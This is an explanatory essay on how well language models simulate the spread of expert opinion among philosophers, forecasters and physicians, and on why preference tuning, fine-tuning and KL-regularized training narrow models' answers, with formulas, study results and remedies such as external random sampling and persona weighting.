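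The answers were scored from 0 ("reject") to 1 ("accept") in steps of 0.25. The average variance of the answers to a question was 0.062 for the philosophers and ranged from 0.026 (GPT-5.1) to 0.043 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) for the models, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models'. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average answer, was about one step for the philosophers and about two-thirds of a step for GPT-5.1's simulated philosophers. On ten questions, all of Claude's simulated philosophers gave the same answer.

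The size of the gap depends on how the researchers handle questions with more than two options. In their manuscript, Shi and Haupt analysed the option with the highest variance. On their project page, they instead use the option with the most responses, and the human variance is then 1.8 to 3.6 times higher.

#### What temperature zero leaves out

At temperature zero, a model's simulated philosophers differ only because their profiles differ. Two real philosophers with the same training and interests can still disagree, and the test's design excludes that disagreement.

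A simulation that gave every profile its correct average answer would probably still have much less variance than the philosophers' answers. In the human sample, the strongest correlation between any feature of a profile and any answer was 0.57, which explains about a third of the variance in that answer. The average correlation was about 0.10, which explains 1%, though several features together could explain more. The models kept between 42% and 69% of the human variance, which may well be more than the profiles can explain.

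Other prediction methods also lose variance. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports a similar test on a Mandarin-language survey, using a variance ratio in which 1 means as much variation as in people's real answers. The ratio was 0.72 for a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, and 0.84 to 0.85 for language models. So low variance alone doesn't show something peculiar to language models. To test for that, Shi and Haupt would have to run each profile many times at a higher temperature, and they list the effect of temperature as a question for future work.

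#### Exaggerated specialists

The models kept as much variance as they did partly because they exaggerated how much philosophers' specialisms predict their views. The strongest correlation between a profile feature and an answer ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 across models.

Sometimes the stereotype was accurate. GPT-5.1 portrayed most philosophers of religion as theists, and most of those in the full PhilPapers survey are. In other cases, the models exaggerated a real tendency. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, or reasoning about what to do. In the models' answers, the average gap was 69 points.

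The models may also have produced some tendencies that real philosophers don't have. One PhilPapers question is about what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological view, it is the survival of the same living organism. Four models made philosophers of biology about 43 points more likely than other philosophers to hold this view, but there was no significant difference in the full survey. Shi and Haupt suspect that the models associate the word "biology" in the profile with the word "biological" in the answer.

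The combined effect is a panel in which specialists in the same field agree too much with each other and the differences between fields are too large. A university that used such a panel to predict how a committee of specialists in ancient philosophy would split might conclude that they would all agree.

For these comparisons, Shi and Haupt's own sample included fewer than five of the relevant specialists who had answered the questions, too few for a valid significance test. The results for ancient philosophy and biology therefore depend mostly on the full survey. For the same reason, "exaggerated" describes the Aristotelian case better than "spurious". Shi and Haupt list it among possible spurious effects because their small sample showed a gap of only 2 points.

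#### The missing answers

The biggest problem with the human data is that 81% of the possible answers are missing. The 277 philosophers chose which questions to answer and gave 5,281 answers, or about 53 per question. If they mostly answered questions on which they have firm views, their answers may be more extreme than the profession's, which would inflate the variance. The variance could instead be too low if they avoided the topics they find hardest.

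Between 30% and 64% of the models' answers are missing as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most gaps, even though Shi and Haupt could read all of its replies. Perhaps it often gave a view on one option of a question but not on the option they analysed. Because of these gaps, the human and simulated variances for a question can come from different sets of philosophers.

Missing answers do even more damage to comparisons between questions. Shi and Haupt checked whether the correlations between answers to different questions were similar for models and people. The match was poor for every model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing best at 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But if each philosopher answered a random 19% of the questions, only about ten would have answered any given pair:

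$$277 \times 0.19^2 \approx 10$$

A correlation based on ten people is very imprecise. Some philosophers answered many more questions than others, so the real number of overlapping answers is probably higher. Still, even a perfect simulation might score badly against such noisy data.

The models' errors were largest on politics and on religious questions such as immortality and the arguments for theism. They were smallest on the question about other minds, where the philosophers hardly disagreed. This resembles the result for economists and calls for the same caution, because a model can easily be right about each individual when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

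Shi and Haupt also trained one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, on answers from an earlier PhilPapers survey. They used direct preference optimization, with a philosopher's real answer as the better response and its opposite as the worse one. The overall pattern of correlations between questions became more realistic, but the variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028. After training, every simulated philosopher gave the same answer on 15 questions.

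Models that answer for themselves also seem to agree with each other more than philosophers do. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a test by the philosopher David Freeborn, who gave the PhilPapers survey to models from several developers. The models often agreed on questions that divide philosophers, and had some distinctive views, such as favouring vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat.

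### Forecasters

Forecasts are a useful addition to these tests because they can eventually be checked against what happened. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 economists each quarter predict figures such as growth, inflation and unemployment. Hansen and colleagues collected details of the participants' education, jobs and employers from public sources. They then had GPT-4o mini play each forecaster, giving it the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from earlier surveys.

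The simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the real ones. For growth and unemployment, they had smaller errors in 63% to 81% of the surveys between 1999 and 2023, depending on the variable and how far ahead the forecast was. Much of this accuracy depended on information from the human forecasters. Without the past median forecasts and the current data, the errors for growth were 1.5 to more than 7 times as large.

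The model's forecasts may also have drawn on later events, since its training data covered those years. Hansen and colleagues instructed it to ignore those events, and it was very bad at recalling exact historical figures when prompted, so it probably didn't simply copy them. But its forecasts could still reflect the 2020 jump in unemployment without exact recall. In a test on 2024, after its training data ended, the median human forecast was often better, though four quarters are too few to be conclusive.

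Simulated forecasts can be accurate without having a realistic spread, and the results for spread were mixed. In the third quarter of 2008, the real and simulated forecasts of unemployment and growth one quarter ahead had almost the same distribution, but the inflation forecasts clearly differed. The two sets of unemployment forecasts also differed in the second quarter of 2020, early in the pandemic. Hansen and colleagues found that the match was not clearly better or worse in uncertain times.

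They also compared the standard deviations and shapes of the distributions, and tested the differences by repeatedly shuffling the real and simulated forecasts together. Most of the differences were too large to be chance, and they were greater for forecasts a year ahead than for the next quarter. Yet the real and simulated median forecasts for inflation a year ahead differed by only 0.01 percentage points, even though the distributions had noticeably different shapes. Comparing only the medians would have made the simulation look nearly perfect.

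The close medians are also less impressive than they seem, because the prompt gave every simulated forecaster the previous survey's median, which could pull the forecasts together. A fair test of whether the model can reproduce the spread on its own would leave that median out.

Unlike the simulated philosophers, the simulated forecasters could differ by chance as well as by profile, because the model ran at temperature 1. Removing the personal details made the forecasts only slightly less accurate, but that doesn't show how much the details contributed to the spread of forecasts. Researchers could estimate that by running each profile many times and comparing the variation within profiles with the variation between them. The Philadelphia Fed publishes forecasts under anonymous identifiers that stay the same across surveys, so researchers could also measure how much of the spread among real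 forecasters comes from lasting differences between them.

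## Why preference-tuned models keep giving the same answer

Eleven of the 12 models that advised on the physicians' dilemmas gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. They ran at temperature 1, so they must have given one recommendation a very high probability in those cases. Preference tuning explains much of this, because the mathematical solution to its standard form turns a modest majority among raters into a near-certain answer.

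### From a 60% majority to a 98% answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward $r(y)$, a score for each reply $y$, to these choices. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance $p$ that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

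If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$.

Next, developers train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the same model before preference tuning. Without this restraint, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of a reply under the new model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model, the training maximises

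$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. This requires $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to have the same value for every reply, which gives

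$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting the reward difference for two replies gives their odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward and trains on the raters' choices directly, but it has the same optimum.

The exponent $1/\beta$ makes the model favor the majority answer much more strongly than the raters do. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference model finds both answers equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds become $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, so the model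 gives A about 98% of the time. If 80% prefer A, the odds are about a million to one. The model would match the raters' shares only if $\beta$ were 1.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | 62% | 92% | practically 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Preference tuning can amplify the most popular answer even when it lacks a majority. If raters' choices between each pair of treatments follow the surgeons' 40–35–25 split from the earlier example, a model tuned with $\beta = 0.1$ recommends drugs alone 79% of the time, operating at once 21% of the time, and operating after a course of drugs less than 1% of the time.

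The first row of the table suggests how strong the sharpening would have to be to produce the medical results. If raters split 56–44, a model would give ten identical recommendations in about 42% of tests with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 92% with $\beta = 0.05$. This is only a rough check, because the companies behind most of those models don't publish their settings and training can stop well short of the optimum.

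Sharpening is sometimes useful. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for some of their experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. If 60% of raters pick the better reply and the other 40% misread the question, a model should not reproduce the mistakes. But the formula contains only $p$, so it treats a 60–40 split caused by carelessness the same as one caused by a real conflict of values.

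### Raters are seldom the experts

The $p$ in the formula describes the people who compared the replies, and for a medical dilemma they may not include any physicians. Suppose physicians favour continuing the newborn's treatment by 56% to 44%, but 60% of raters prefer the reply that recommends extubation. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an impartial reference model, the tuned model recommends extubation about 98% of the time. Its total variation distance from the physicians is 0.54, which is worse than the 0.44 for a model that always recommends continuing treatment.

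Raters also judge whole replies, so $p$ can reflect tone, length or clarity as well as the recommendation. If the replies that recommend continuing are better written, training can raise the probability of that recommendation even if no rater had a view on it.

This may help explain why the models' answers did not vary more on the dilemmas that divided physicians more. Sharpening shrinks all variation, but it keeps the order: with an impartial reference model, the questions on which raters were most evenly split remain the ones with the most variable answers. If raters had split as physicians do, some trace of the physicians' pattern should have survived. Slocum and colleagues' formula therefore accounts for how little the models varied better than it accounts for where they varied. (With only ten answers per dilemma, though, a faint trace would have been hard to detect.)

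### A correct solution to the stated problem

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this narrowing is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set, rather than a training fault that more data or a better algorithm would fix. Under common settings, even perfect training, with unlimited computing power and good data, would leave nearly all the probability on one kind of answer.

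Their argument starts from the logarithm of the odds between any two replies:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

When two replies are equally likely before tuning, a small difference in reward makes one far more likely than the other afterwards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a common value. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-rewarded reply $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, which is more than $10^{43}$. No reward fitted to human choices is accurate enough to justify that much confidence in a gap of 0.1.

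When two replies earn the same reward, the last term disappears, and the tuned model keeps the reference model's odds between them, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model gives one reply 99 times as often as the other, so does the tuned model. This kind of training can't make a rare answer more common relative to a frequent one just because the two are equally good.

When the rarer reply has the higher reward, $\beta$ determines which reply is more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar reply has a reward of 0.75, and an unfamiliar one, which the reference model produces about a seventh as often, has a reward of 1. The tuned model is equally likely to give either reply at $\beta \approx 0.13$. It favors the familiar reply at higher values and the unfamiliar one at lower values. Both replies have a substantial probability only within a narrow range of $\beta$, and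 that range would be different for another pair of replies.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the KL penalty because a single number, the penalty's weight, controls both how closely the model follows the reference model and how widely it spreads its answers. This attribution can mislead, because removing the penalty would make the optimum even narrower, with nothing to keep the model from always giving the best-rewarded answer.

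### Training on answers that can be checked

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the raters with a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong 50% of the time, solves it with algebra 30% of the time and with a diagram 20%. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of each correct solution rises by a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ relative to the wrong answers. Errors almost vanish while algebra and diagrams keep their 3-to-2 ratio, which is what developers want on a settled question.

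The same method is dangerous on a disputed question if the answer key lists only one answer. If a medical benchmark marked "continue" as correct for the newborn and "extubate" as wrong, training would push the odds towards 22,000 to 1 in favor of "continue", even though 11 of the 25 physicians chose "extubate". Accepting both answers would avoid this, but the model would keep its earlier split between them, which came from its training text and not from physicians.

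Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further than GX-Chen and colleagues and argue that even equally rewarded answers drift apart during training. A model learns from the answers it samples, so it gets more practice on the ones it already gives often. In their simplified setting, the odds between answers $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

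$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the amount by which answer $i$'s reward exceeds the current average. In the mathematics example, both solutions start with $a = 0.5$, but algebra's term is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ and the diagram's is only 0.10, so algebra pulls ahead. Following the equation until errors have fallen to 1% leaves algebra at 82% and diagrams at 17%. Their ratio has gone from 1.5 to almost 5, although nothing in the reward favoured algebra.

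Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is unavoidable under this objective, and that a KL penalty merely opposes it, seems too strong. The equation leaves out the penalty. With a penalty, the objective has a single optimum, where the ratio is back to 3 to 2. The two analyses are compatible if the optimum describes where training would end and the equation describes how the model changes before then. Real training stops before reaching the optimum, and some developers use no penalty, so a model can end up narrower than the formula for the optimum predicts.

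### Raters prefer familiar text

If raters had no preference between two answers, the optimum would leave their odds unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters usually do have a preference, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. In their model, the reward that developers learn is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

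plus a term that is the same for every reply to the question. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and the reference model's own probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

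Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. Among equally good replies, the tuned model then exaggerates whatever the reference model already favoured.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. Raters tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another. An increase of one standard deviation in predictability raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. In four further datasets, the preferred reply was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 had made the choices in one of these datasets, so the bias also appears when an AI model is the rater.

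For a one-word answer, $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$ give $\gamma = 6.7$. If the reference model splits 60–40 between two equally good answers, the tuned model would then give the more common one 94% of the time. The implications for longer replies are less clear, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average predictability of each token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. Some of the effect they measured could also reflect real quality, since predictable text may be clearer and therefore more helpful.

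Typicality bias can hide expert disagreement because it favours answers that are common in text. If most web pages about a condition recommend surgery, the bias can lead a model to recommend surgery almost every time, even if surgeons are evenly split and the raters have no opinion.

### What tuning does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains an early example of the side effects. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After further training, including RLHF, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large.

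In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the question from multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single token, to answers in free text. They asked each model the same question 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that answer was right. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many tuned models were not, and these were usually overconfident.

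Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining penalises miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, it would predict better by shifting some probability away from the answers it favours, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. Preference tuning doesn't correct this error in the same way, because it rewards the better reply instead of an accurate probability. They isolated the effect of preference tuning by comparing three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters: the pretrained model, a version also trained to imitate example replies, and that second version after preference tuning with DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that DPO worsened calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

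Reasoning in writing before answering also made base models miscalibrated on mathematics, but in the opposite direction from preference tuning. Their most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up a much smaller share of their replies than that accuracy would justify. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated in this way only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which it can't do on a hard problem.

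A model can be poorly calibrated and still give better answers, because choosing the most likely answer every time is right more often than sampling. But someone who asks ten times and gets ten identical replies learns almost nothing about how uncertain the answer is. The base models were well calibrated to the truth, but that doesn't show that their answers to the newborn case would have matched those of a panel of physicians.

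### Where in training the variety disappears

Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines which stage reduces the diversity of replies most, using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. The researchers generated 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

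| Stage | Think models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same three stages and ended up about equally narrow, but they lost diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the example replies. The Think models imitated reasoning written by only two other models, while the Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources. The Instruct models started from the already narrowed Think model, and fine-tuning on the broader examples recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO had little effect on the Think models, probably because they had little diversity left to lose.

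The formula doesn't fully explain these results, because the biggest losses came before the models were trained on preferences. Imitation can also narrow a model's answers. If the examples contain one answer to each question, the best imitation gives that answer every time. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked Tulu 3, another open model family, to write poems. A diversity score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The contents of the examples could explain the difference.

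Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of diversity among all replies with the loss among correct ones. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one programming benchmark, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions. Olmo models that skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

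No such check is possible for the newborn case, and answers to questions of this kind seem to lose the most diversity. The Think models lost 78% of their diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics. However, Karouzos and colleagues measured how similar the texts were, not which side each reply took. The Think models' replies still contradicted each other fairly often, which could mean that several positions remained or that the models were incoherent. The Instruct models' replies contradicted each other less.

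Switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore the variety, and it made their answers to hard problems much less accurate. The loss of variety also affects the common practice of asking a model several times and taking the majority answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, taking the majority answer made every model less accurate, because the models converged on the misconception. A user who took agreement between 16 replies as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

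Jang and colleagues also trace models' failure to reproduce a split written in the prompt to the training that teaches them to follow instructions.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

A model that recommends continuing treatment by default could still be useful if it argued for comfort care when asked to. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep this ability after training. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options expressing opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, varying the strength of the training instead of comparing its stages, and tested them on new questions.

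After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and the models became even worse at switching sides when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weaker. When a model failed to follow an instruction to switch, it could usually no longer recognise which option matched the requested view. Much less often, it recognised the matching option but didn't choose it. The ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer but eventually declined too.

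Preference tuning can therefore damage steerable pluralism as well as distributional pluralism. If a hospital told a preference-tuned model to reason as a clinician who puts avoiding suffering first, the model might still give its default recommendation. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, and commercial models learn from many kinds of examples, so the loss in practice could be much smaller.

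### Some models vary too much

Narrowing is common but not universal. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the variety of four small tuned models with that of people. Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

$$C = \sum_y p(y)^2$$

They divide the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model varies too little. In the newborn case, $C$ is about 0.51 for the physicians, so a model that always recommends continuing would have a ratio of about 2.

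On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the smallest Qwen model's ratio was close to 1. On programming problems, where the measure was how similar two programs were in structure, both Gemma models varied too little, but both Qwen models varied more than the human programmers. The Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was too narrow on opinions and too varied on code.

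This is good evidence that language models don't inevitably have narrow output distributions. It is weaker evidence that tuned models preserve useful variety, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may therefore have been errors. Like the entropy gap, the ratio also doesn't show whether the model and the people favour the same answers.

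### Tuning helps where people agree

How tuning affects a model's match to human opinion depends on how divided people are. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. It scores each model by how much closer the model comes to the human distribution than an even split among the options would. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and zero is no better than the even split.

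They then compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94) and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8. On the most divisive questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76–24. The physicians' median entropy on the medical dilemmas was higher, at 0.855. If the same threshold held for experts, tuning would worsen the match on more than half of those dilemmas. But SimBench's answers come mostly from the general public, so the threshold might differ for physicians.

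A statistical breakdown of the results suggests that tuning raised the score by 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow the instructions better, and lowered it by 1.7 points by narrowing the models' distributions. The net effect was positive because people mostly agree on many of the benchmark's questions. The same models could have shown the opposite result on a benchmark of only disputed questions.

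Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL penalty, which is often said to make a model concentrate on one answer instead of covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this, showing that either direction can preserve several answers or only one, depending mainly on how strong the penalty is and how much the rewards differ.

The comparison may also understate how much tuning harms the advice people receive. Hu and colleagues read the base models' distributions from their token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, the method that suits tuned models best. If they had counted the tuned models' actual answers, tuning would probably have stopped helping at a lower level of disagreement.

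## Getting a model to reproduce the spread

Suppose a hospital has a model play 25 physicians, and all 25 recommend continuing the newborn's treatment. The hospital can try remedies that range from changing one setting to retraining the model. Some aim to make the answers more varied, and some aim to give every good answer equal weight. Others aim to match the proportion of a named group that gives each answer, and only these are distributional pluralism.

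The difference matters most when a panel leans strongly one way. If physicians split 22–3, a model that always gives the majority answer has a total variation distance of 0.12 from the panel, while one that gives both answers equally often has a distance of 0.38. With two options, equal weighting is closer to the panel than always giving the majority answer only if the majority is smaller than 75%.

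### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature needs no data and no extra computing, but it makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the reply, including tokens that make no sense. Suppose a model recommends continuing 98% of the time, the recommendation depends on one word, and each of the reply's 300 tokens has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 lowers the share of "continue" only to 94%, but raises the chance of at least one nonsense token from 3% to 34%. At a temperature of 1.4, Slocum and colleagues saw a preference-tuned model's short stories begin to break down into strings that weren't words.

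Multiple-choice answers avoid this problem because they are only one token long. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 1,506 questions from surveys of Americans. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22. Using the best single temperature for all questions lowered it to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature for each question lowered it to 0.11. But choosing a temperature for each question requires already knowing the public's answers, which makes the model's estimate unnecessary.

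### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, changes only the prompt. The user asks for, say, five possible responses and the probability of each. To get more unusual responses, the user can ask only for those with a probability below 10%.

Zhang and colleagues say the method works because a model with a narrow output distribution gives the most typical reply to each kind of request. It answers a request for one joke with a very common joke, but a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a set that resembles the variety in its training text. In one test, direct requests to name a US state kept producing California and Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote probabilities for the states, their average over ten trials was close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

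In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The gains were larger for more capable models. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but asking for too many responses at once lowered their quality.

Asking a model to attach probabilities to its answers may not make the answers more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling, which asks for these probabilities, did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could list up to 20 answers to simple questions, it covered 67% of the possible answers with a plain request and 62% when also asked for probabilities.

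The larger problem for expert disagreement is that the method targets how often each view appears in the training text, which may differ from the share of experts who hold it. A user can ask about experts explicitly, but then the model is just stating a distribution. Jang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two approaches on 100 survey questions.

### Drawing the answer outside the model

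A stated distribution becomes a set of varied answers if an ordinary program makes the random choice. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the shares from a survey of the experts or, if there isn't one, ask the model to state them.
2. Have a program draw a random number between 0 and 1. For a 56–44 split, a number below 0.56 means "continue" and any other number means "extubate".
3. Tell the model to write a physician's answer that recommends the chosen option.

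The program has to make the draw because models are bad at choosing at random. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Telling a model to follow a sampling procedure in its reasoning therefore doesn't help much, because the procedure needs a random number to start from. They also tried eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time from a distribution they described, and the average distance from the target was never below 0.43. Two prompts that asked the model to describe the same distribution had an average distance of 0.03.

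*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists a related technique called String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings as the source of randomness. Choosing at random outside the model seems simpler when the options are known in advance.

For a simulated panel, this is probably the best remedy to try first. It takes one or two extra calls and reproduces the chosen shares, apart from random variation. It also reproduces any error in those shares, which matters most when the model estimated them itself. If the hospital has its physicians' individual answers, it can pick a physician at random and use all of that person's answers, which also preserves the correlations between answers to different questions.

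### Personas and communities

Another approach is to describe a different expert in each prompt. This fails if the model gives each persona its most likely answer. Suppose half of a panel are specialists in newborn care, 60% of whom would continue treatment, and the other half are general paediatricians, 52% of whom would, making 56% of the whole panel. Even if a model's estimates of both groups were exact, every simulated physician could recommend continuing, because that is the most likely answer in each group. More detailed personas help only where the details predict the answer, and models can exaggerate how strongly they predict it, as the simulated philosophers showed.

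Choosing more representative personas doesn't solve this. Jang and colleagues based their personas on the characteristics of people who had answered each survey question, and asking the model to state the percentages was still more accurate.

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to restore the variation within each group. For each question and country, a model picks relevant characteristics such as religion or education, and the method builds groups from public statistics. If 20% of a country's people are over 65 and 30% have a degree, it gives older graduates a weight of 6%, although the real share may be lower because fewer older people went to university. A model then writes several viewpoints for each group and estimates how someone with each viewpoint would answer. The method averages these estimates within each group and then across groups.

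Wu and colleagues compared their method with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the answers of several models, each trained on text from a different community. They tested four models on 28,763 combinations of question and country. Their method's Jensen–Shannon distance from real opinion (the square root of the divergence) was 8% to 26% lower than Modular Pluralism's, depending on the model and the set of questions. With Qwen3-14B, the distance on the full set was 0.276, compared with 0.337 for Modular Pluralism.

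Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population. Wu and colleagues found that the method made larger errors for groups with more weight, so equal weighting may help by giving the worst estimates less influence. The improvement is therefore not evidence that equal weights represent a population better. The tests covered only the general public, and applying the method to experts would require statistics about the profession, such as its mix of specialisms and workplaces. The method also estimates only percentages, so a program would still have to draw individual answers from them.

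Using models from several companies could add variety without personas. It would help most on questions where the models differ, and the tests described earlier found that they differed more on medical priorities than on economic policy. Even then, the share of each answer would depend on which models someone chose to include.

### When simulated experts talk to each other

A hospital might also want to simulate a committee of physicians who discuss a case before deciding. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested whether groups of models reach agreement as often as groups of people.

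The task was a well-known logic puzzle, the Wason card selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Players say which cards they must turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

Shao replaced each participant in 100 recorded group discussions with a model that started from that person's pre-discussion answer. In the 45 discussions where every human had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups when the model answered directly and 95.6% when it reasoned first.

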